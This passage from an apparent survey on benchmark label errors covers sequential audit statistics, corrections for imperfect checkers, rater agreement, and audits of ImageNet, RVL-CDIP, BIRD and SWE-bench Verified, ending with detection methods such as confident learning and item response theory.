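Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost considerably with a method called ATLAS, which they present in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. They developed it for wildlife records from Kenya, where conservation payments can depend on which species the records show. It works roughly as follows:

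1. A program groups the records by label and camera station. From the checks so far, it predicts the error rate e in each group.
2. It picks a group at random, favouring large groups and those with uncertain labels. It measures the uncertainty as √(e(1−e)), which is greatest when half the labels are probably wrong.
3. An expert checks one random record from that group. The program compares the verdict with its prediction and weights the difference by how likely it was to pick that record. This keeps the estimate unbiased even though some groups get more checks.
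4. For each possible overall error rate, the program places imaginary bets that the true rate is higher or lower. If the rate is correct, these bets are fair, and a fair bet is unlikely ever to multiply its stake many times over. The program rules out a rate once either stake has grown about 44-fold. The remaining rates form the interval.

The 44 comes from the 95.5 percent confidence level. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever growing 44-fold, no matter how often anyone checks it. With one bet in each direction, the total chance of wrongly ruling out the true rate is at most 2 in 44, or about 4.5 percent.

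Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS by replaying audits on 33,403 wildlife labels that experts had already verified. ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows stopping at any time. It still needed only 814 when it picked records uniformly at random, so most of the reduction came from how it calculates the interval rather than how it chooses records.

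The saving was smaller on the relabelled ImageNet validation images, where ATLAS needed 1,394 reviews and the earlier method 2,216. A fixed sample with a Wald interval would have needed only 748, assuming the auditor already knew how much the results vary. An auditor who can choose a sample size in advance may therefore be better off with a fixed sample. A margin of 2 points is also too wide for a benchmark whose builders expect a 1 percent error rate. Like all the methods so far, ATLAS assumes that the expert's verdict is correct.

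### Checkers who miss errors

If the ImageNet organisers drew the images for their spot check at random, their 5 errors in 1,500 give a Wilson interval of 0.14 to 0.78 percent, far below the roughly 12 percent that Volkov and colleagues found in the validation set. The validation and test images came from the same procedure, so chance in sampling can't explain the gap. The organisers must have accepted many labels that the later reviewers rejected, either because they overlooked errors or because they applied a more lenient standard, and checking a larger sample in the same way would not have fixed either problem.

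If a checker's mistakes are measurable, it is possible to correct for them. Let θ be the true share of wrong labels, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of wrong labels that the checker catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags. The share of items flagged, q, is then:

$$q=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\theta+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives:

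$$\theta=\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. Suppose a checker flags 6 percent of the items, catches 60 percent of the errors and flags no correct items. The true error rate is then 0.06/0.60, or 10 percent.

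Upper limits grow in the same way. If this checker finds nothing wrong with 100 items, the true error rate could be as high as 5 percent instead of 3. Chembu and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors their annotators catch. If they caught 60 percent and raised no false alarms, the upper limit for CausalDriveBench would rise from 2.39 to 4.0 percent.

Correcting for false alarms lowers the estimate. If the checker who flags 6 percent also flags 2 percent of the sound items by mistake, the estimate drops from 10 to 6.9 percent. Missed errors and false alarms can also cancel out. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to a program that looks for errors in BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The program flagged 37.2 percent of the items. It caught 86 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the sound items, so the corrected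 estimate was still about 37 percent, with an interval of 30 to 43 percent.

When errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, and the checker still catches 60 percent of wrong labels and flags 2 percent of correct ones, more than three-quarters of the flagged items are correctly labeled. The share of items flagged can even fall below the checker's usual false-alarm rate, and the formula then gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review that uses the same correction, sets such estimates to zero.

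To measure how often a checker misses wrong labels or flags correct ones, someone has to mix in items whose correct labels are already certain. Guo did this with the annotator who judged 41 percent of the decidable labels wrong in the part of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet. On the control images, the same annotator caught 10 of 14 wrong labels (71 percent) and flagged no correct ones. Dividing 41 by 0.71 gives a corrected estimate of 57 percent. Because the catch rate is based on only 14 labels, the interval around that estimate runs from 40 to 90 percent.

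An interval that ignores the uncertainty in the checker's rates will be too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for this uncertainty by simulation, redrawing the sample and both of the checker's rates 10,000 times, applying the formula each time and working out the interval from the spread of the results. Checking more items doesn't help beyond a certain point, because the uncertainty about the checker remains. In Guo's case, more control images would probably have helped more than more images from the benchmark.

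The correction also assumes that the checker's rates are the same for every kind of item. A checker may notice nearly every cat labeled "dog" but hardly any snakes labeled with the wrong species. Control items can also lead us to overestimate the checker's accuracy, since known errors tend to be obvious.

Even a well-staffed review can leave many errors in place. In November 2025, BIRD's builders released a new version after a review led by five doctoral students and engineers from industry. Zhou and colleagues had found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 items, and 47 of them remained in the new version. By their count, the review fixed at most 31 percent of the errors in the sample. The reviewers may not have looked at every item, but users of the new version still get the wrong labels.

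### Agreement between checkers

Builders often have two people check the same items and treat their agreement as a sign of quality, but the raw percentage can be misleading when errors are rare. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had two raters look for fatal flaws in questions written by language models for *BenchBench*, which tests how well such models design benchmarks. The raters agreed on 142 of 146 questions, or 97.3 percent. At least one rater flagged 5 questions, and they disagreed on 4 of those, so both flagged only 1.

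Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose each rater flagged 3 of the 146 questions, which fits the figures. If they had picked those questions at random, they would both have called a question sound with probability (143/146)² and both have flagged it with probability (3/146)². Together, these make 96.0 percent. So nearly all of the agreement could have come from two people saying "fine" most of the time:

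$$\kappa\approx\frac{97.3-96.0}{100-96.0}\approx0.32$$

Zheng and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales. It compares disagreements instead of agreements. The raters disagreed on 2.74 percent of the questions, and chance would have produced 4.04 percent:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{2.74}{4.04}\approx0.32$$

The raters agreed that most questions were sound, but not on which ones were flawed. The error rate is therefore 3.4 percent if one rater's flag is enough and 0.7 percent if both raters must flag a question. The alpha is also uncertain because the raters flagged only five questions. If both had flagged one more of those five, it would have been 0.56.

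The raters also scored each question from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Alpha was 0.02 for whether the recorded answer was correct and −0.88 for ambiguity, much worse than chance. Zheng and colleagues think agreement was low because the raters used the scale differently and most scores were near the top. They treated these scores only as rough guidance, which seems right.

Agreement measures are more useful for finding categories that need a better definition. In CausalDriveBench, two annotators separately judged how things in 50 scenes affected the car, and their overall kappa was 0.81. It was only 0.63 for "dormant" things, which have no effect yet but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian waiting by a crossing. About 20 percent of the questions concern dormant things, so some recorded answers depend on judgements that trained people disagree on. The check of 365 questions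 may not have revealed this, because 83 percent of the questions have only two possible answers. When such a question has no clear answer, a guess will match the recorded one about half the time, and the check counts a match as correct.

High agreement doesn't mean that the checkers are right, as Klie and colleagues point out. Suppose two people each miss 40 percent of the errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss only 16 percent. If they share the same misunderstanding, both will miss the same 40 percent and agree perfectly on those items. Two non-experts would probably both have accepted the sidewinder that ImageNet calls a "Saharan horned viper", and a third wouldn't have helped. Catching such an error takes someone with different knowledge, such as a herpetologist, or evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the original source of the photograph.

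### A sample compared with a complete review

RVL-CDIP is one of the few benchmarks where a sample can be compared with a complete review. In 2023, Larson, Leach and others checked 1,000 training documents from each of its 16 categories and estimated that 8.1 percent had wrong labels. Larson and Leach have since had all 400,000 documents reviewed, mostly by seven undergraduate volunteers over about two years. The volunteers received batches of 1,000 documents from one category, along with written criteria for that category, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each document fit. The project lead then checked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. In a test of agreement on 1,500 documents, the reviewers' kappa was 0.74.

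The complete review found that 8.97 percent of the training documents had wrong labels. Both figures leave out documents that fit more than one category. If those are also counted as errors, the error rate is 9.8 percent in the sample and 10.45 percent in the complete review.

The gap of 0.9 points is about twice the sampling error of the earlier estimate, so it is probably not just luck. Larson and Leach suggest two explanations: people who review a whole category see more borderline documents, and they notice some patterns only after thousands of pages. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", but the reviewers noticed only late that they are more common under "presentation". Another possible explanation is that the team revised its criteria during the two years, which could have changed what counted as an error. The figure from the complete review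 may itself be too low, since nobody rechecked most of the "yes" answers.

The sample covered 5 percent of the training documents, and its estimate of the error rate was within a percentage point of the rate found by the complete review. But to correct the wrong labels, the team also needed to know which of the other 304,000 training documents had them, and the sample could not show that.

### What a spot-check report should state

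A reader can judge a spot check only if the builders report how they did it. The CausalDriveBench report is better than most, and it still leaves some gaps:

| What to state | The CausalDriveBench check |
|---|---|
| The set that the sample stands for | The 7,285 released questions |
| How items entered the sample, and any weights | At random within each group of questions, in proportion to its size |
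| The sample size, the reason for it and the rule for stopping | 365 questions, about 5 percent; no reason given |
| Who checked, and how many people saw each item | One annotator per question, who had not reviewed the scene before |
| What the checkers saw | The images, map data and question, but not the recorded answer |
| What counts as an error | Any answer that differs from the recorded one |
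| The number of errors, with an interval and its type | 3 errors; Wilson interval of 0.28 to 2.39 percent |
| The number of items that the checkers could not decide | Not given |
| Results for each important category | Not given |
| How many known errors the checkers catch, and how often they raise false alarms | Not given |
| Agreement between checkers, with the counts behind it | Kappa for labelling 50 scenes, but not for answering the questions |

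If some items remain undecided, the builders can calculate the error rate twice, once counting them all as sound and once counting them all as wrong. They should also publish the checked items with their verdicts, so that someone with different expertise can recheck them.

Builders should also report what they did about the errors they found. Correcting only the errors in the sample hardly improves the benchmark. At an error rate of 0.82 percent, CausalDriveBench would have about 60 wrong answers, and fixing the 3 that the annotators found would leave about 57.

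## How many errors remain in benchmarks that people have checked?

Researchers long studied wrong labels mainly in training data and tended to assume that test labels were right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined that assumption on ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged items when a trained classifier gave their recorded label a low probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. They said whether the item showed the recorded class, the class the program suggested, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the recorded class, the item counted as an error.

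On average, about half of the flagged items were errors, and the error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3 percent. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. These figures are minimums because people checked only items that the program had flagged. For ImageNet's validation images the minimum was 5.8 percent, and a team that later checked all of them found about twice as many wrong labels.

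That later review of ImageNet is one of four recent audits of well-known benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier checking | What the auditors examined | Share they found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation images) | Crowd workers voted on each image | All 50,000 images | About 12% |
| RVL-CDIP | None known beyond the archive's own cataloguing | All 400,000 pages | 10.5% |
| BIRD (development set) | The maintainers reviewed it again in 2025 | 200 random tasks of 1,534 | 34% before that review, at least 23.5% after it |
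| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers reviewed each task | The 138 tasks of 500 that one model kept failing | 59.4% of the 138, so at least 16% of the 500 |

The percentages are not directly comparable, since each team had its own definition of a fault.

### ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues labelled the 50,000 validation images from scratch and published the result in August 2026 as ReImageNet. They recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50. None was an expert in wildlife, but some were keen on dogs or cars. Each annotator worked on a group of related classes, typically about seven, so that someone labelling one breed of terrier had similar breeds in mind. Annotators drew a box around each object and gave it one or more classes. They saw suggestions from image-recognition programs but could ignore them.

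Before labelling anything, the annotators looked through each class's pictures and wrote a working definition. Some class names fit their pictures badly. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" is nominally for spikes of grain, but the overwhelming majority of its pictures show maize. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. In such cases the team preferred to rename the class rather than discard the pictures. They would have counted more errors if they had held every picture to the original definition.

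Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines once, using what earlier studies had found, but they had to revise them repeatedly. The first rule was to label every visible object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. When annotators zoomed in on people standing near a fountain, they found T-shirts and socks a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The new rule covered only objects that stand out at first glance. The team also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face, and they added tags for imitations and reflections. Because the rules changed partway through, annotators are now going back over images they had already finished, though the team expects only minor changes.

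Their counts are as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the recorded label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, different from the recorded label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the recorded label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, not including the recorded label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

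The second, fourth and fifth rows add up to 6,036 images, or 12.1 percent, which is the "about 12 percent" of wrong labels. Nearly a third of these images show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, so relabeling can't fix them. Only 57 percent of all the images have exactly one correct label and carry that label, as the benchmark assumes.

The estimate that 33.3 percent of pictures have several classes is less certain than the error rate. Earlier relabellings put the share between about 15 and 22 percent, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original rule of labelling everything. Some of these pictures show a single object with two correct names, such as a wall clock that is also an analog clock.

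Many of the wrong labels arose because annotators voted yes or no on a label taken from the search query. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". It also identifies pairs of classes that nobody could tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "missile" and "projectile, missile". A more careful vote on each picture would not have helped with these pairs.

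### RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP's builders took their labels from the catalogue of the tobacco litigation archive. They warned in 2015 that the archive had "missing or erroneous tags" and that the categories were not perfectly distinct, but they published no definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could count errors.

They read 1,000 documents from each of the 16 categories and tried to describe what each category contained. When two categories contained the same type of document, they usually assigned that type to the category where it was more common. Cheques made up 8.8 percent of the "budget" documents and 3.8 percent of the "invoice" documents, so under this rule a cheque labelled "invoice" is an error. The rule is sensible, but the original cataloguers may never have had it in mind. The categories had no definitions, so some of the errors are departures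 from the archive's usual practice.

Using these criteria, the volunteers who reviewed all 400,000 pages found 10.5 percent of the labels faulty:

- 5.2 percent of the pages fit none of the 16 categories.
- 3.8 percent belong in a different category.
- 1.5 percent fit the recorded category and at least one other.

Another 1 percent remained undecided. As with ImageNet, many of the faulty pages have no correct label. Some show only the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". Of the 494 pages with a phrase of this kind, 375 have the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every classifier labeled all 54 such pages in the test set "advertisement".

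The "letter" category has the highest error rate, with 31.3 percent of its labels faulty. About half of the documents with faulty labels fit no category, and most of the others are memos. The auditors describe the line between letters and memos as "frequently unclear" in their criteria, so this rate is probably less certain than the 1.5 percent for résumés, whose format is hard to mistake.

The highest published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8 percent, which means the model disagreed with the recorded label on about 480 of the 40,000 test pages. But 3,677 test pages have the wrong label, because they either fit no category or belong in a different one. Even if all 480 disagreements fell on those pages, the model still matched the wrong label on about 3,200 of them. To do this, a model has to pick up the archive's mistakes from the training data or from other clues on the page, since better understanding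 of documents could hardly lead it to the wrong labels.

### Near copies, stamped codes and personal data

Larson and Leach found that 35.2 percent of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a copy or near copy in the training set. They counted two scans of the same page as copies, and also two examples of the same form with different entries, because a form's layout largely reveals its type. A program picked the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the images and text. On 1,472 pairs judged by hand, the program made no false matches but missed 17 percent of the real ones, so the true share is probably higher than 35.2 percent.

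Standard forms account for much of the overlap, which affects 82 percent of the "specification" pages but only 2 percent of the file folders. The validation set overlaps with the training set at almost the same rate as the test set, 35.4 percent. The copies are therefore spread throughout the collection, and dividing the pages again at random would not remove the overlap.

About 92 percent of the pages in a sample of 11,200 also have a code number, which the parties stamped on documents they handed over during the lawsuits. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because they came from the same filing cabinet. On handwritten pages, 99.9 percent of the codes begin with 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, and it gave the recorded category 69 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing.

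Models do use the codes. When the auditors erased them from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a public model trained on RVL-CDIP, dropped from 95.2 to 84.2 percent. Four image models not trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate, so erasing the codes had not simply made the pages harder to read.

A separate audit found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages (4 percent), including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. This affects whether anyone should share the benchmark, but not what a score means. The auditors replaced each detail with an invented one of the same type, printed to match the original. In a test on 445 résumés, a classifier gave the same answers before and after the replacements, so researchers lose little by using the cleaned version.

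### What happened when the auditors fixed everything

Larson and Leach corrected the labels they could, removed pages that didn't have exactly one clear answer, dropped test pages with copies in the training set, and erased the codes. This left 23,132 of the 40,000 test pages. They then retrained 13 models on the corrected training pages, without the codes.

All 13 models scored higher on the corrected benchmark than on the original, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, even though they could no longer rely on copies and codes. The best model, LayoutLMv3, went from 94.8 to 96.5 percent. Correcting the labels and retraining raised scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points, while removing the copies lowered them by 0.9 to 3.1 and erasing the codes by at most 0.4. Part of the gain came from leaving out test pages that had no right answer.

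The old scores were fairly close to the corrected ones partly because wrong labels lowered them while copies raised them. Nobody could have known in advance that these effects would offset each other, and they don't for every model. Donut, which the auditors did not retrain, scored 95.2 percent on the old test but only 86.0 percent on the corrected one.

### BIRD

Each task in BIRD has a question in plain English, a database, sometimes a hint, and a recorded query in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A system's answer counts as correct if its query returns the same result as the recorded one. Zhou and colleagues drew 200 tasks at random from the development set, the part of the benchmark with public answers. Two doctoral students judged each task independently, and two professors of database systems settled the disagreements. The team also compared its verdicts with errors that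 other people had reported and rechecked every conflict.

The reviewers found faults in 68 of the 200 sampled tasks, or 34 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval is about 28 to 41 percent, and even the low end is far above the error rates for ImageNet and RVL-CDIP. The sample matched the full set in difficulty and in the mix of databases.

In addition to the random sample, the team examined 109 tasks where the maintainers had changed the query in a way that changed its result, and confirmed that all 109 had been wrong. Together the two groups contain 166 faulty tasks, which Zhou and colleagues sorted by cause:

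| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded query is wrong | 134 | It returns one account although several fit the question |
| The question has more than one meaning | 14 | A district's "highest average score" could be that of one school or of the whole district |
| The question assumes something untrue of the data | 8 | It asks for the hair colour of "the" superhero who is 185 cm tall, and there are several |
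| The database contradicts itself | 7 | Two tables give different numbers of posts for the same day |
| The hint is wrong | 3 | A question about the racing driver Michael Schumacher has a hint about Alex Yoong |

The first row is probably too large in proportion, because the team found many of these tasks by looking for corrected queries.

Of the 68 faults in the random sample (see the section on spot checks), 47 were still there after the maintainers' review of November 2025. At least 23.5 percent of the sampled tasks therefore remain faulty, and more if some of the maintainers' changes were mistaken. The recorded query differs in 475 tasks, almost a third of the set, between the version that Zhou and colleagues audited and the new release. But in many of these tasks the old and new queries return the same result, or the maintainers changed the question as well, so the number of edits is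 a poor measure of how many errors a review removed.

### SWE-bench Verified

Of the four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified had the strictest check before release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

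Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the problem description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or flagged another serious problem. In one typical task, a user reports that a software library ignores a setting called "copy". A solution passes the tests only if it prints a warning whose exact wording the library's developers chose in a later discussion, so someone who had read only the user's report could not have guessed it.

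The developers flagged vague descriptions in 38.3 percent of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1 percent. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks in total and acknowledged that this was probably too many. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was the audit of 138 tasks described in the section on filtering. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that it did not mention. One task, for example, comes from a code change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The description covers only one, but the tests cover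 all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed. Another 5.1 percent of the tasks had other faults.

Together these come to 82 faulty tasks. The auditors had picked tasks that a model kept failing, so the other 362 tasks are probably in better shape. Even if all of those are sound, 16 percent of the benchmark is faulty, although three developers had approved every task. OpenAI does not explain why the first reviewers missed so many faults. They may not have been familiar with the programs, and it is hard to foresee every correct solution that a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI had many failed attempts at the tasks to learn from.

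OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to elicit anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash output details of the description and the exact fix.

Contamination makes faulty tests more harmful. If a test requires a detail that the description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a model working from the description would usually fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced this parameter.

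OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, argued that the replacement had worse problems than the original. In a comment, someone who had audited all of SWE-Bench Pro reported that 15 to 24 percent of its tasks were unsolvable for much the same reasons. OpenAI later did its own audit, reached an even higher estimate and withdrew its recommendation.

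### Why the checks missed so much

Most of these errors began with information created for another purpose. The search queries were meant to find candidate pictures, and the archive's categories were meant to help people find documents. The tests on GitHub were written to check that one particular change worked, and OpenAI points out that a correct solution can fail such tests. Answers written specifically for a benchmark can also be wrong, as in BIRD, whose annotators often wrote the wrong SQL query.

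The causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | Where it is common | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The label comes from a query or catalogue entry | ImageNet, RVL-CDIP | Let checkers see the competing categories |
| Nobody defined the categories | RVL-CDIP, some ImageNet classes | Write definitions, then recheck whole categories |
| More than one answer is valid | ImageNet, BIRD | Accept every valid answer, or reword the question |
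| The tests reject correct solutions | SWE-bench Verified | Rewrite the tests or complete the description |
| The annotator made a mistake | BIRD | Correct the recorded answer |

Only replacing wrong labels with right ones will leave many faults in a benchmark. In RVL-CDIP, 63 percent of the faulty pages fit either no category or more than one. Of the 2,916 ImageNet images that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors, the workers agreed on the program's alternative label for only 1,428. They saw both classes in another 597, so the recorded label was incomplete rather than wrong.

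More checkers alone would not have solved these problems. Ten people shown a picture of a school bus with the label "passenger car" may all accept the label. It seems to help more to give checkers something the first group lacked, such as the list of competing classes, a written definition or a set of failed attempts.

### Auditors also disagree

Auditors make mistakes too, and the error rates they report may reflect their own standards as much as the benchmark's quality. ImageNet is a good test case because two teams have relabelled its whole validation set. Beyer and colleagues produced the earlier relabelling, ReaL, in 2020. They collected possible labels for each picture from six image classifiers. If all six agreed with the recorded label, they kept it without human review. Five crowd workers judged the possible labels for each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, up to eight labels at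 a time.

Volkov and colleagues sorted ReaL's labels in the same way as their own, which allows a comparison:

| Share of the 50,000 images | ReaL (2020) | ReImageNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded class absent, another class present | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| No class assigned | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Wrong labels in total | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Several classes | 14.9% | 33.3% |

Most of the difference in the total comes from pictures without a class. In ReaL, these are pictures for which no label got enough support from the crowd workers, and some may just have been difficult. ReImageNet's annotators were told to choose "not sure" over "none" whenever they had doubts. Without these pictures in either set, the error rates are 9.7 and 8.6 percent.

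The two relabellings found similar numbers of wrong labels, but Guo found that they disagree on 14 percent of the images, presumably about whether the recorded label is right. If so, only 6 to 7 percent of the labels are wrong according to both teams, about half of what either team counted. Someone who wants to remove wrong labels from ImageNet could start with those labels, since two teams with different methods rejected them.

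Neither team is clearly the better judge. ReaL's crowd workers often struggled with animals, so Beyer and colleagues counted the recorded label as a sixth vote on animal pictures, which meant that the labels being checked influenced the result. ReImageNet's annotators had more training and better definitions, but they all came from Europe, and some classes, such as "abaya" (a robe worn mainly in Muslim countries), were unfamiliar to them.

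Partial relabellings of ImageNet differ even more. By the same count, the labels that Tsipras and colleagues collected for 10,000 images imply an error rate of 18 percent, while those that Vaishaal Shankar and others published in 2020 for 20,000 images imply only 4.5 percent. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Shankar's team mainly aimed to record additional objects in each picture, which may be why they rejected so few of the existing labels.

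Estimates of BIRD's error rate vary so widely that a single figure means little on its own. Zhou and colleagues cite one audit that found errors in 6.9 percent of the development set and another that found them in 50.1 percent. Their two doctoral students, working from the same instructions, initially disagreed on 41 of 298 tasks. The rate depends heavily on whether an ambiguous question counts as an error when the recorded query fits one of its meanings. Estimates for SWE-Bench Pro are closer together. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and human engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks found 34.1 percent.

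The objection is a good reason to distrust any single figure, especially one without a published definition of an error, but it is a much weaker defence of the benchmarks. Even the lowest ImageNet estimate, 4.5 percent, is about 15 times the 0.3 percent estimated from the organisers' spot check. Many faults also leave little room for disagreement. Strict and lenient auditors can agree that a page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" is not an advertisement, and that a hint about Alex Yoong does not help with a question about Michael Schumacher.

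## Can AI models find the remaining errors?

Reviewing all of RVL-CDIP took volunteers about two years. AI models can shorten such a review by picking out the items most likely to be wrong. Most methods flag an item for checking when strong models agree on an answer that differs from the recorded one. For example, one MMLU question asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth, and the recorded answer is the destruction of the ozone layer. As *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out, the right answer is a sudden reduction in the animals available as food, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

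The share of disagreements that expose a faulty item varies widely between benchmarks. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), people checked every model error on several older benchmarks. The share of errors caused by faults in the benchmark ranged from 0 to 93 percent, and was more than half on most of them.

Precision and recall describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong items that the detector flags. Low precision wastes reviewers' time on correct items, and low recall leaves errors in the benchmark.

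### Confident learning

Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published a method called confident learning in 2021. It compares the labels with a trained classifier's predictions, roughly as follows:

1. Get a prediction for each item from a classifier that has not seen that item's label. One way is to split the data into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four.
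2. For each class, take all the items with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable of them. If it isn't the recorded class, flag the item.

Suppose the threshold for "school bus" is 0.90. If a picture labelled "passenger car" gets a probability of 0.93 for "school bus", the method flags it. Classes need separate thresholds because classifiers give some of them lower probabilities. For a breed of terrier that looks like five others, the average probability might be only 0.50, so a threshold of 0.90 would miss nearly every error.

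Confident learning works well for scattered mistakes, because a classifier trained on a thousand correctly labelled buses will not be misled by one wrong label. It fails when the same mistake occurs often, because the classifier learns the mistake as a rule. The RVL-CDIP classifiers, for example, had learned to label pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" as advertisements, so confident learning would not flag those pages. Splitting the data into parts doesn't help, because every part contains the mistake.

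Guo tested a related measure on ImageNet's validation images, ranking them by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Of the lowest-ranked images (about 4 percent of the set), 58 percent had wrong labels, compared with 11.1 percent overall. But those images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. To find the rest, reviewers would have to check many higher-ranked images, where more of the labels are correct.

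### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It models the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly, given the test-taker's ability and the item's traits. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 AI models and seven benchmarks, using the four-parameter version:

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the recorded one, and θ is the model's ability. The other four letters describe the item:

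- b is its difficulty.
- a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability changes with ability.
- c is the probability for a very weak model, which on a four-option question is often near 0.25.
- d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the recorded answer is wrong, stronger models match it less often, and the curve slopes down towards a low d. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the probabilities are:

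| Ability θ | If d = 1 | If d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 34% | 22% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 2 (strong) | 91% | 3% |

Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare how well the two versions explain the models' answers:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(d=0)-\ell(d=1)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the observed answers are more probable under the curve. Suppose the weak model in the table matches the recorded answer and the other two don't. This pattern has a probability of about 1.1 percent if d = 1 and 18.7 percent if d = 0. The second is 16 times as probable, Δℓ is about 0.93, and the item goes near the top of the list for review. (In the real test, a, b and c are also fitted again for each version.)

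Of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95 percent had wrong labels. A much simpler rule, which counts how many of the ten best models disagree with the label, reached 91.5 percent. The same count over all the models reached only 73.5 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving more weight to the strong models.

These figures are less reliable than they look because the labels Land and Bikel used to evaluate their detector came largely from an AI. GPT-5.4 combined several strong models' assessments of each item and decided whether the recorded answer was right. A precision of 95 percent therefore means that GPT-5.4 confirmed 95 percent of the detector's flags, excluding items it classified as subjective. If the strong models all make the same mistake about an item, the detector will flag it and GPT-5.4 will probably confirm the flag. The researchers also read flagged items themselves,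 and some of the errors are obvious. In one pair of responses about business etiquette in Japan, the response labelled as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Recall is more modest, since the method finds a little over half of the faulty items by GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 judged 81 percent of the 874 items with a positive Δℓ to be mislabelled or subjective, which is roughly 710 items. It judged the same of 3 percent of the other 18,300 or so, which is roughly 550.

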